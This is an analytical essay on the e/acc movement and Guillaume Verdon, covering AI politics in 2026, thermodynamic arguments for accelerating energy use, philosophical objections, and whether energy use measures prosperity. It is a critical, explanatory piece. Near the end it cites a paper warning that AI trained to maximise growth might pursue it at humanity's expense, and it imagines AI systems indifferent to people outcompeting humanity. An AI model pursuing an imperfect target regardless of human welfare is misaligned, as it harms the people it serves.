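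Campaign spending did not reliably win politicians' agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a Republican who won the governorship of Florida and then supported the state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

How much AI mattered to voters is less clear. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their choice. Yet earlier that autumn the pollster David Shor, quoted in thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues by importance to voters. People readily call something important when a pollster names it, and the exit poll also covered data centres, which many voters blame for their electricity bills. Candidates did think the subject was worth advertising on. Ynet counts 659 Democratic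 advertisements that mentioned data centres in this election cycle, and none from 2020 to 2024.

### Verdon's claim to have won

Verdon made his claim before most of this happened. In the interview released in July 2026, he told Manifold that policy follows opinion and that he had set out to shift opinion to prevent too much regulation of AI. "And we won, right? At least for now," he said. He added that the fight was continuing and the pendulum might be swinging back.

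He had some grounds for saying so. Trump had revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, Congress had passed no safety law, and the state laws left companies free to release what they liked.

But the federal government had begun to hold models back. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, because officials worried about its use in cyberattacks. Altman told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. Officials had already blocked Anthropic's Fable over the same worries. OpenAI hoped for a general release within a few weeks, but Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, called the intervention the clearest sign yet that America had a licensing system for the most advanced AI. Opponents of regulation had kept such a system out of the law, but the government had improvised one without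 publishing a standard for what counts as safe.

By November, Verdon's side was losing badly by his own test, public opinion. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good. Shor had found that large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action, even after he reminded them of the risk from China.

The industry can still block new federal laws. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and Trump could veto whatever passed. But a federal law to override state AI laws would normally need 60 votes too, which makes it harder for the industry's allies in Congress to override those of California, New York and Illinois.

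### How far e/acc caused the policies

Several people who paid for the campaign against regulation had connections to e/acc. Andreessen named its founders as patron saints in 2023 and helped fund Leading the Future two years later. Joe Lonsdale, another investor who gave to the group, interviewed Verdon on his podcast in the episode *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*. The movement also defined itself in opposition to effective altruism years before the Pentagon did.

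In Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, the political scientist Henry Farrell calls e/acc an important part of the thinking behind Musk's project to cut the federal bureaucracy, and gives particular weight to Nick Land's ideas. But Farrell lists many other causes, and would be startled to learn that Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, had been reading such online manifestos.

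The dates weaken the case that e/acc influenced Andreessen's opposition to the state laws. Mathur credits him with launching e/acc alongside Verdon, which would mean that a founder of the movement was also funding the fight. But Verdon told Manifold that Andreessen and others took up the label after Verdon's notes had spread. Andreessen already held similar views, and had published *It's Time to Build* in April 2020, two years before e/acc existed. He also had large investments in AI companies. With those views and investments, he would probably have fought the state laws even without e/acc.

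The Pentagon attacked effective altruism for its own reasons. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for some purposes. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, responded in a post reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *Department of War*. He demanded "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose and accused the company of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism. Hegseth was angry about a contract and used effective altruism as a convenient name for what he disliked about the company.

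Officials and donors followed their existing interests in the most revealing cases, where those interests conflicted with e/acc. Verdon wants no regulation for now, while Leading the Future asks for "a national regulatory framework", its strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News for *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Such a framework suits large companies, which mainly want a single set of rules. Verdon also fears a merger of the state with the AI laboratories more than almost anything else, yet the administration decided who could use GPT-5.6, demanded unrestricted military use of Claude, and reportedly discussed taking ownership stakes in AI companies.

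E/acc probably had more effect on how people in technology talked and what they chose to work on. It gave founders and investors a cheerful name for their side and a single opponent to mock. Verdon told Manifold that former doomers often write to thank him, and that some have started companies instead of joining a safety laboratory. These are his own anecdotes, and nobody has counted how many people moved in the opposite direction.

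## Whether physics can show that using energy is good

Verdon also told people in technology that physics supported their side. His argument rests on the claims that matter is more likely to arise and last if it captures and dissipates more free energy, and that people ought to speed this process up. The first is a claim about nature that physicists can test, but the second is a claim about value and would need its own argument even if physicists confirmed the first.

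### The Crooks relation

A film of two billiard balls colliding looks much the same backwards. A film of an egg breaking does not, although the laws that govern each atom in the egg work equally well in both directions. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks derived a formula that ties this difference to heat:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

P(forward) is the chance that a small system follows a particular path while something pushes on it. P(reverse) is the chance that it retraces the path when the pushes come in reverse order. Q is the heat released along the way, T is the temperature of the surroundings, and k, Boltzmann's constant, converts temperature into energy. A path that releases heat equal to kT is 2.7 times as likely as its reverse, and one that releases 10kT is 22,000 times as likely. A cell dissipates about 20kT when it splits one molecule of ATP, its main fuel, and a path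 that releases that much heat is about 500 million times as likely as its reverse.

Verdon's phrase "exponentially more likely" comes from this exponent. But Crooks compared each path with its own reverse, and Verdon uses the result to compare different paths. A boulder that has fallen off a cliff is much less likely to come back up than one that has rolled off a kerb, but that doesn't tell us whether boulders more often fall off cliffs or roll off kerbs.

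### England's bound on self-replication

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, applied this reasoning to anything that copies itself. Suppose each copy produces new ones at a rate g and turns back into its original ingredients at a rate d. In a short time t, the chance that one copy becomes two is gt, and the chance that the new copy then reverts is dt. The first is g/d times the second, so an averaged version of the Crooks relation gives

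Q/T + ΔS ≥ ln(g/d)

Here Q is the average heat released in making a copy, ΔS is the change in entropy inside the system, and ln is the natural logarithm. The units are chosen so that k equals 1. When something multiplies much faster than it reverts, the copying is hard to reverse, and the formula gives the least entropy that the copying must produce.

England's early draft, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012), includes the example of an RNA molecule that copies itself in a test tube. It doubles in about an hour, and its half-life is about four years. England assumed that the internal entropy hardly changes, which leaves only the heat to calculate. He then asked what would happen if DNA, which lasts far longer, were to copy itself by the same reaction at the same speed.

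| | RNA | DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Half-life | 4 years | 30 million years |
| g/d | 35,000 | 260 billion |
| ln(g/d) | 10.5 | 26.3 |
| Least heat at 25°C, in kilocalories per mole | 6.2 | 15.6 |
| Heat the reaction releases, in kilocalories per mole | about 10 | about 10 |

England's figures for the least heat are 7 for RNA and 16 for DNA. RNA can release its minimum but DNA can't, so DNA could not copy itself this way in an hour. England thought this might help explain why RNA came before DNA. He also estimated that a gut bacterium, *E. coli*, releases less than three times the minimum heat when it divides.

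The formula gives the least heat a replicator must release. It doesn't show that replicators releasing more heat do better, just as an airliner needs a certain amount of fuel to cross the Atlantic, but the airliners that burn the most aren't necessarily the most likely to arrive. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019), a review, rearranges the formula to give the fastest growth that a given amount of heat allows. By that calculation, 10 kilocalories per mole would let the RNA double every six seconds. It actually takes an hour, because the pieces have to meet and join, at a speed that depends on chemistry the formula leaves out.

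The same is true of free energy in general. The books in a library can sit for centuries without burning, even though burning them would release a great deal of heat. Thermodynamics limits what can happen, but how fast it happens depends on barriers such as the temperature at which paper catches fire. Thermodynamics alone therefore can't justify going faster.

Even England's minimum for the heat released is in doubt. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, points out that d must be the rate at which a copy turns back into exactly what it was made from. England used the time water takes to break RNA, but that reaction leaves different pieces behind. The true reverse reaction uses up pyrophosphate, a by-product of copying. When pyrophosphate is plentiful, chemists have seen RNA break down at about a minute per unit instead of four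 years. A replicator could then release less heat than England's minimum without breaking any law of physics.

At the actual death rate of *E. coli* bacteria, about five in 10,000 per generation, the minimum falls to 7.6kT, less than the energy of a single ATP molecule. Kolchinsky compares this with the roughly 330 billion kT that a bacterium dissipates when it divides. The limit is so far below the real figure that it explains almost nothing about bacteria.

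Kolchinsky does not dispute the general link between heat and irreversibility. *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015), a mathematical note on England's paper, derives it again in a different way. People go wrong when they turn that link into a law about what grows.

### Dissipative adaptation

Verdon relies more on dissipative adaptation, a bolder idea that England developed next. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), which England co-wrote, argues that matter driven by an outside source of energy should drift towards arrangements that absorb and dissipate energy unusually well, even if nothing in it can reproduce. England made the case more fully in 2015.

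If a ball sits in a tray full of hollows, a well-timed shake can throw it over a ridge into the next hollow, where friction turns its energy into heat. The ball then has too little energy to climb back. Over many shakes, it tends to end up in places it reached by absorbing a lot of energy and then losing it.

But England's formula for the relative odds of two outcomes also depends on how much energy each arrangement stores and how easily the system can reach it. Absorbed energy alone determines which outcome is more likely only if these other factors are equal. England thought they might be roughly equal across a vast number of arrangements, and treated this as a hypothesis to test case by case. They are certainly not equal for the person and the rock in Verdon's comparison. Rocks give off less heat than people, but the universe contains far more of them because they are much easier to make.

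England also warned that having absorbed energy in the past doesn't guarantee that a system will keep absorbing it. When a singer shatters a wine glass, the glass absorbs the sound very well until it breaks, and the pieces absorb hardly any. A civilisation that climbed the Kardashev scale until it destroyed itself would have a similar history.

The evidence for dissipative adaptation is mixed. In one experiment, 40 metal beads in oil under a high voltage gathered into branching shapes that dissipated energy faster than randomly scattered beads. Kachman, Owen and England (2017), in *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, simulated particles that could form and break bonds while a force shook them rhythmically. The particles formed structures that resonated with the rhythm, and the extra energy these structures absorbed helped them last. *Quantum dissipative adaptation*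 (2021) reports the same tendency in a simple quantum model.

Hridesh Kedia, England and two colleagues found nearly the opposite when they simulated networks of springs that could each rest at either of two lengths. Over a range of shaking strengths, the networks settled into shapes that absorbed little energy. So driven matter often adapts to whatever is driving it, sometimes by taking in more energy and sometimes by taking in less.

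### Robots and low rattling

England was also the senior researcher on an experiment that points to a different rule. For *Low rattling* (2021), Chvykov, Berrueta and colleagues built small robots, each with a body and two flapping arms. The arms don't touch the floor, so a robot on its own stays in place, but several robots inside a ring push each other around.

The team put three of the robots in a ring and had them all flap in the same pattern. Most of the time the robots jostled their way into one of a few regular "dances", stayed in it for a while, then broke up and found another. There was a more than 99% chance of finding them in one particular 0.1% of the possible arrangements.

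Rattling is the team's measure of how disorderly the robots' response to the flapping is. They predicted that

p ∝ e^(−γR)

where p is the long-run chance of finding the robots in a given arrangement, R is its rattling, and γ is a number close to 1. An arrangement that responds smoothly stays as it is, while one that gets random kicks soon turns into something else. Sand on a vibrating metal plate collects along the lines where the plate is still for the same reason.

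The theory also passed a harder test. The researchers chose two flapping patterns that produced mostly different dances and switched between them at random. As they had predicted, only arrangements that were calm under both patterns survived.

A vigorous dance can absorb plenty of energy and still have low rattling if the movement is regular. An arrangement lasts because its movements fit the force that drives it, and heat output is a poor guide to that fit. Northwestern Engineering (2021), the university's account of the research, describes the low-rattling rule as applying to active matter whose motion is messy enough, and Chvykov and colleagues say that it can fail when arrangements also differ a lot in stored energy. Three robots in a ring are a poor model of a civilisation, and so are the shaken particles behind dissipative adaptation.

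### When more dissipation makes things worse

Living things have to dissipate energy, but dissipating more may not make them work better. Baiesi and Maes (2017) tested this on models of processes inside cells in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*. One model was of kinesin, a protein that burns ATP to haul cargo along fibres in the cell. As they raised the concentration of ATP from 1 to 10 millimoles per litre, kinesin's dissipation kept rising, but the share of fuel energy that went into hauling peaked at about 3.5 millimoles per litre and then fell.

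Similarly, a model of the body's 24-hour clock kept the steadiest time at an intermediate rate of dissipation. The two results are enough to refute a general rule that more dissipation means better functioning. They don't prove that wasting energy harms survival, since a cell that needs its cargo quickly may do better with an inefficient motor.

Some physicists still defend a law of maximum entropy production. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) presents a model in which evolution ends at the highest possible rate of entropy production. It notes that others have published counterexamples, though supporters say these fall outside the law's scope. *A Formal Physical Framework for the Origin of Life* (2026) proposes a version in which a system follows the history that dissipates the most in total. The system may then dissipate less for a while if this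 leads to an innovation that lets it dissipate much more later.

That version suits Verdon's interest in long-lasting civilisations and avoids the problem of the shattered glass. But it is hard to test, because almost any pause can count as preparation for later growth. It also gives no particular support to haste, since a civilisation that delayed powerful AI for ten years and survived for a billion years could easily dissipate more energy in total than one that died out because it rushed.

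### Hume's gap

Even if the physics were right and the universe did favour whatever uses the most energy, that alone would not show that using energy is good. In 1740 the Scottish philosopher David Hume noticed that writers on morals often move from how things are to how they ought to be without explaining the change. His point was that a conclusion about what we ought to do needs at least one premise about what matters. For example, the fact that a mushroom is poisonous is a good reason not to eat it only for someone who wants to stay healthy.

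E/acc's argument depends on an unstated premise, that people ought to help along whatever the universe favours. This premise is hard to believe once it is stated openly. A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should feed younger living things. Even if the doctor's science were accurate, refusing to treat her for that reason would be monstrous. And if entropy were what mattered, black holes would matter more than people, because they have far more of it.

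Some philosophers think Hume's gap can be crossed. John Searle argued in 1964 that if Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars, it follows that Jones ought to pay. If this argument works, it is because promising is a practice in which people knowingly take on obligations. People have made no such commitment to use up the universe's free energy, so Searle's argument doesn't show that they ought to.

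Verdon's two reasons for extending the process do supply moral premises. The duty he sees to people who could live in a larger civilisation is a serious claim, but it doesn't depend on thermodynamics or gain any strength from it. Gratitude to the process that made us is less convincing, because the same process produced smallpox, and few people regret eradicating it.

### Moore's objection to evolutionary ethics

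Like e/acc, the English philosopher Herbert Spencer based morals on a trend in nature. In the late 19th century he taught that conduct is better the more evolved it is. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore attacked this idea in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore argued that if "good" simply meant "more evolved", asking whether something more evolved is good would be as silly as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried, but the question is sensible. He added that "survival of the fittest" means only that whatever is fittest to survive does survive.

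Energy use fails the same test. Someone who learns that one civilisation uses a thousand times as much power as another can still ask which is better, and would want to know what life is like in each before answering.

Moore's argument doesn't rule out that goodness is some physical quantity. "Is water H₂O?" was once a sensible question too, and the answer turned out to be yes. But chemists had to show that H₂O accounts for what water does, including the gases it gives off when a current passes through it. To make a similar case, Verdon would have to show that energy capture accounts for our firmest judgements about good and bad, including the judgement that using more energy doesn't make a torturer any better.

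### Helping along the inevitable

Verdon presents acceleration as both a law of nature and a cause that needs supporters. If growth in energy use is inevitable, it will happen without supporters, but if people can stop it, they need a reason not to, which the physics doesn't provide. The German jurist Rudolf Stammler raised this problem for Marxists in the 1890s, remarking that nobody forms a party to bring about an eclipse of the moon.

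Marxists had an answer to why anyone should work for something inevitable, and e/acc supporters can borrow it. Unlike an eclipse, a revolution happens through what people do, so joining a party can be part of how it comes about. Engineers who build reactors could likewise be the means by which the trend toward greater energy use continues. This makes it coherent to take part in something inevitable, but it doesn't show that taking part is good, because someone who campaigns against a reactor is as much a part of nature as the engineer who builds it.

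According to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, supporters often answer the is-ought objection by saying that there is no point in fighting the universe, because you will lose. That would be sensible advice for someone who planned to break the second law of thermodynamics, but nobody in the debate over AI plans to. Pausing AI for twenty years would not be fighting the universe in any physical sense, because a world that paused would obey the second law as strictly as one that didn't.

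### Measurement and survival

E/acc's supporters have better replies than these. One is that values have to be tied to something measurable, or people will call whatever they like "good" and never find out they were wrong.

Verdon is right that vague goals are easy to abuse. But we can also measure things that nobody thinks make a country better, such as the number of beetles in it. Doctors measure blood pressure because long studies showed that lowering it prevents strokes, which people already knew were bad. Energy use could play a similar role if it tracked something that people have reason to care about. Someone would have to check whether it does, and keep checking, because a measure can stop tracking what it stood for.

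A stronger reply is that whatever ignores fitness disappears, as Verdon's slogan "accelerate or die" implies. On this view, asking whether growth is good is pointless, because eventually only those who pursued it will be left to answer.

Anyone who wants their values to last has to care about survival. The Shakers, a Christian sect that settled in America in 1774, are a good example. They believed in the equality of the sexes, made beautiful furniture and did not have children. They numbered several thousand at their height in the 19th century, and today only two or three are left. The point is a fair one to raise with people who discuss AI policy as if no rival existed.

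Yet the Shakers' decline shows that a community needs new members, not that they were wrong about the equality of the sexes. Fitness limits which values can last, but it still allows many ways of life. Using more energy is only one way to survive, and often not the best. Bacteria have lasted for over three billion years on tiny amounts of power, while most of the large animals of the last ice age, which needed far more, are extinct.

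The argument from survival also offers no reassurance to anyone who cares who survives. If AI systems with no interest in people outcompeted us, that would be a success under Verdon's theory. Someone who thinks it would be a disaster is judging the winners by a standard other than survival.

### The debate between Leahy and Verdon

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, put several of these objections to Verdon in person. Their conversation, MLStreetTalk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), was released on 3 February and lasted about three hours. Leahy opened by asking whether any technology should ever be banned, and Verdon eventually agreed that some might have to be.

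Leahy and Verdon spent most of the debate on general philosophy. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, a viewer's running notes, records that Leahy reached the main argument about AI only after about two hours and 40 minutes. He argued that a civilisation which keeps rolling dice, with no plan to stop or to remove the bad faces, will eventually roll its own extinction. Verdon said institutions should improve but it was far too early to act. Leahy asked how anyone would know when to act, and Verdon had no clear answer.

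Leahy said that he cared about things like puppies, happiness and friendship. Verdon asked why he liked friendship, then answered that evolution had made people like it. Leahy accused him of confusing "is" with "ought". The viewer thought this unfair, since Verdon was only explaining where the feeling came from. Verdon's explanation is probably true, but it doesn't count against friendship, because evolution presumably also gave him his enthusiasm for growth, and a natural origin would discredit both or neither.

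The oddest exchange was about vacuum collapse. Physicists think empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If so, a bubble of the lower state could in theory form, expand at almost the speed of light and destroy every atom it reached. Nobody knows how to start one. About half an hour in, Leahy used the idea as an example of a technology too dangerous to share. An hour later, after Verdon said that e/acc was about maximising free energy, Leahy asked whether its supporters should therefore want to collapse the vacuum.

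The viewer called this "bad faith", arguing that any goal looks mad when taken to an extreme. Someone who wants to stop AI progress, for example, could do it by killing everyone. But, as a commenter replied, stopping AI is an instrumental goal for people like Leahy. They want humanity to survive, so they have an obvious reason not to kill everyone. Verdon had offered growth as the thing that makes everything else good, so no deeper goal limits how far to pursue it. It is therefore fair to ask what that goal implies in strange cases.

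The question works as an objection to one of Verdon's goals, the faster entropy production of the 2022 *Notes*, because a collapsing vacuum would release energy on an enormous scale. It doesn't work against the goal of capturing energy, since nobody would be left to capture any, and still less against the goal of persistence. Verdon's answer in the debate, maximising free energy, fits none of these goals. Taken literally, it would mean putting out the stars to save their fuel, so he presumably meant capturing more free energy.

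Leahy's question was therefore a fair test of a slogan but a poor way to learn what Verdon wants. Verdon briefly granted during the debate that free energy and growth were not the only things he valued in themselves. This sensible position gives him an easy reason not to disturb the vacuum. It also requires him to decide how much growth is worth when it conflicts with his other values, which he cannot work out from Crooks's or England's formulas.

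## Whether energy use measures prosperity, and how long it can grow

Energy use could still be a useful gauge of prosperity if it rises and falls with things people have reason to want, as it mostly does for the world's poorest people.

### Energy and poverty

About 655 million people have no electricity, and two billion cook with polluting fuels such as wood, charcoal and kerosene, according to figures that the World Bank (2026) and four other international bodies published in June. Smoke in the home kills about 3 million people a year. Most people without electricity live in sub-Saharan Africa, where the number of rural people without it rose from 376 million in 2010 to 447 million in 2024. E/acc supporters who say the world needs much more energy are right that these people do.

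Rich countries all use a lot of electricity. The think tank Energy for Growth Hub plotted countries' electricity use against their income in *(Re) Introducing The Empty Quadrant* (2026) and found that every country with an income above $30,000 a person uses at least 4,000 kilowatt-hours a person each year, a constant draw of about 460 watts. The Hub does not claim that electricity directly causes wealth. Each probably drives the other, because richer people buy air conditioners and reliable power lets factories earn more.

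Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro (2025), in *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution*, report an even closer correlation, 0.94, between countries' energy use and the size of their economies. But they compared national totals, and a country with more people usually has more of both. India uses far more energy than Switzerland and has a larger economy, but the average Swiss person is much richer.

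Energy use per person can also be a misleading measure of prosperity. An open wood fire wastes most of its heat, so a family that replaces it with an electric hob may use less energy and live longer. Iceland generated 48,424 kilowatt-hours of electricity per person in 2024, but most of that went into smelting aluminium and, increasingly, running data centres. The Hub treats both as ways of exporting energy.

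### Where the benefits level off

In *Human well-being and per capita energy use* (2022), Rob Jackson of Stanford University and colleagues looked for the point at which using more energy is no longer associated with better lives. They compared per capita energy use in 140 countries with nine measures of health, happiness, living standards and the environment, and examined how well the best-performing countries did at each level of energy use.

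On eight of the nine measures, including life expectancy, infant mortality and happiness, the best results improved steeply with energy use and then levelled off between 10 and 75 gigajoules per person a year. Five of the eight levelled off by 30 gigajoules. Air quality, the ninth measure, kept improving up to 125 gigajoules.

Seventy-five gigajoules a year is about 2,400 watts, and is close to today's world average of 79 gigajoules per person. Americans used 284 gigajoules each in 2018, according to Stanford University's *Stanford study finds high energy use provides little benefit for health* (2022). Andreessen's plan to raise everyone to the American level and then increase that 1,000-fold would bring annual use to 284,000 gigajoules per person.

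Jackson and colleagues conclude that today's energy, shared equally, could give everyone at least 95% of the best results on every measure if nothing else held them back. That is a large condition, because the researchers looked at what the best performers achieve with 75 gigajoules, and a typical country with that much energy does worse. Other researchers have put the levelling-off point higher, in some cases above 200 gigajoules.

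Defenders of growth can also object that some of these measures have an upper limit. Once every household has a toilet, access to sanitation can't improve however much energy a country uses. Bangladesh, one of the ten best performers relative to its energy use, also benefits from vaccines that scientists in richer countries invented. A similar study in 1930 might have found that life expectancy was levelling off, and it would have missed the later gains from antibiotics.

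This is a good reason not to assume that 75 gigajoules will always be enough, but a weaker reason to measure prosperity by energy use. The antibiotics saved lives, and they would have been just as valuable if the laboratories had used half the power.

### More output from each unit of energy

Until 1973, energy use and economic output in the United States rose so closely together that people spoke of an "ironclad link", as the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey recalls in *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP*. The oil shocks of the 1970s ended this link, and energy use stayed roughly flat while the economy kept growing. Electricity use kept pace with the economy until the mid-1990s, then fell behind too.

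The United States used 96 quadrillion British thermal units of energy in 2025, or about 101 exajoules. That was less than the record set in 2007, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *The 250-year history of U.S. energy consumption* (2026). The economy grew by roughly 40% over the same period, but by Verdon's measure the country declined slightly.

Energy use has levelled off or fallen in many countries, even after adjusting for trade. Ritchie (2021), in *A number of countries have decoupled economic growth from energy use*, added the energy that goes into imports and subtracted the energy that goes into exports. This adjustment checks whether rich countries look efficient only because factories in Asia now make their steel and televisions. Sweden's economy has grown substantially since 1995, while its energy use per person has hardly changed.

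Energy use can also overstate progress. Contucci and colleagues cite historical estimates that England and Wales produced about 21 cents of output per kilowatt-hour before industrialisation but only 11 cents in its early phases, because the first steam engines burned so much coal. Energy use therefore grew nearly twice as much as the economy did. In modern America, energy use instead understates progress. According to figures in EPRINC's *U.S. Energy Intensity 1949-2025* (2026), the economy grew to 9.5 times its 1949 size while energy use per dollar of output fell to 30% of its 1949 level, so total energy use less than tripled.

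Contucci and colleagues fear that companies will adopt profitable AI before anyone makes it efficient, as happened with machines in England. American electricity use is rising again, by 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025, and Koomey attributes part of the increase to data centres. But data centres still use a very small share of the world's energy, whereas coal came to power most of the English economy.

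### When the measure becomes the target

Suppose two data centres do the same work, but one has new chips and uses 100 megawatts, while the other has old chips and uses 200. Anyone who judged them by energy use would rank the second twice as high, although it achieves nothing extra. At $70 a megawatt-hour, its owner would pay about $61 million more a year for electricity.

That bill is the main reason energy use is normally evidence of prosperity. People rarely buy electricity unless they expect to get more value from it than they pay, so a company that doubles its power use has probably found more useful work to do.

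Suppose a government that wants to climb the Kardashev scale pays companies $80 for every megawatt-hour they use. The owner of the efficient data centre could then make $10 on each extra megawatt-hour by putting the old chips back or filling a hall with electric heaters. Power use would rise, but it would no longer measure how much useful work anyone is doing.

The British economist Charles Goodhart pointed out in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control people, and economists now call this Goodhart's law. Khrushchev complained that Soviet factories made the heaviest chandeliers they could, because planners measured their output in tonnes.

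Energy use can't be faked, but it is easy to raise by wasting energy. This undercuts Verdon's claim to Fridman that energy is hard to game. Verdon objects to pleasure as a measure because a badly chosen loss function invites solutions nobody wanted, and that objection applies equally to energy.

Verdon's 2026 formula, power multiplied by intelligence per watt, handles the example correctly. The wasteful data centre has twice the power and half the intelligence per watt, so the two data centres score the same. But nobody can measure intelligence the way a meter measures energy. Verdon gets a sensible answer by giving up the appeal of the joule, which was that every observer would agree on it.

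In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) think the pursuit of growth is more dangerous if machines do it. They warn that companies in an economy devoted to endless growth would train advanced AI to pursue exponential growth, possibly at humanity's expense. They want developers to replace maximising with "satisficing", which means aiming for enough and then stopping. This is sensible advice for anyone using an imperfect measure, because the most wasteful ways of raising it usually come after the useful ones have run out.

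Effective accelerationists' argument about efficiency is much more convincing for AI than for growth in general. They argue that efficiency saves little energy because of the rebound effect. A factory owner who cuts the energy needed for each product, they say, will use the savings to make more products. But American energy use has not risen with the economy since 2007, so rebound does not always cancel the savings.

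### Data centres and finished software

Engineers have recently cut the energy needed for a given AI task at least tenfold each year, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Yet data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, and those built for AI used 50% more, because people ran many more tasks and chose ones that need more energy. Making a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short written answer. Electricity use is a poor measure of how much work AI does, because a kilowatt-hour can power much more of the same work than it could a year earlier.

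The total was 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, or about 1.75 exajoules, which is around 0.3% of the world's energy supply. The IEA expects it to reach 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, about 3% of all electricity.

It also estimates that any economic growth AI brings would raise world energy demand by only 1–4% in 2035. Most of the gains would go to office work in rich countries, which uses little energy per extra dollar earned. An AI boom that made many people richer could therefore move humanity up the Kardashev scale by less than 0.002.

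AI can also produce a lot of activity but much less finished work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from those that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

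| What the researchers counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Across four app marketplaces, new apps became more common overall, but people spent no more total time on them than before, judging by ratings and downloads in the first three months.

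Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to launch. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up very poorly for a shortage of the other. In a simple formula with that elasticity,

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is finished software, X is code and H is human effort. If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. Raising X to 2.8 lifts Y to 1.24. Raising it to infinity would lift Y only to 1.26, unless people also did more or AI took over their part of the work.

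AI may well take over more of it, since models have improved quickly. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly. But a government that treated data centres' electricity use as a sign of prosperity would be measuring something near the top of the table, while its citizens benefit from what is at the bottom.

### How long energy use could grow

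An energy measure has another problem as a long-term goal, because steady growth reaches physical limits surprisingly soon. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, worked out when. If the world uses D₀ of energy a year now and its use grows at a constant rate r, then after t years it uses D₀e^(rt). It reaches a limit L when

t = k / r, where k = ln(L/D₀)

Nachtrieb and Smith take D₀, the starting level of energy use, as 633 exajoules a year. The Sun puts out about 12 quadrillion exajoules a year, or 19 trillion times as much. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 30.6, so energy use growing at 15% a year would match the Sun's whole output in 204 years (30.6/0.15). At 2% a year, it would take 1,530 years.

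| Limit | k | Years at 2% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 9.1 | 450 | 60 |
| Enough waste heat to boil the oceans | 10.0 | 500 | 67 |
| Using up the fusion fuel (deuterium) in the oceans | 20–22 | 1,000 | 147 |
| Using as much energy as the Sun puts out | 30.6 | 1,530 | 204 |
| Having to expand faster than light to keep growing | 36–42 | 2,080 | 237 |

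Waste heat limits growth in energy use because the Earth must radiate that heat into space and can radiate more only by getting hotter. Fusion would add to the problem by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed in seawater. After the 67 years, there would be enough waste heat to keep the Earth's surface at 100°C, though the deep oceans would take longer to warm up. Nachtrieb and Smith's figure leaves out the greenhouse effect, which would bring the date forward by about five years.

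One of the two, Steven Smith, works for Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which could profit if industry moved into space. The paper calls collecting solar power there the "obvious next step". Smith's job is a reason to check the paper's assumptions, most importantly the 15%, though it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

World energy use is growing much more slowly than that. Electricity demand rose by 3% in 2025, about 2.3 times as fast as total energy demand, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026), so total demand rose by about 1.3%. Electricity use by data centres and electric vehicles grew faster than 15%, but industry, household appliances and commercial buildings still accounted for most of the increase. Nachtrieb and Smith account for the slow growth of most energy use in a separate simulation, where AI's energy use grows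 at 15% and everything else at 2%. But they start with too high a share for AI. They assign it 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, which is the share that the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* gives for all data centres, including those that store photographs and run websites.

If data centres alone grew at 15% a year, starting from 1.75 exajoules, they would need ln(633/1.75)/0.15 years, or about 39, to reach the 633 exajoules that the world uses now. Their waste heat would be enough to boil the oceans in about 106 years instead of 67, and their demand would match the Sun's output in about 243 years instead of 204. Nachtrieb and Smith's main point still holds, because the growth rate matters far more than the starting point, and starting from a figure 360 times smaller delays both dates by only about 39 years.

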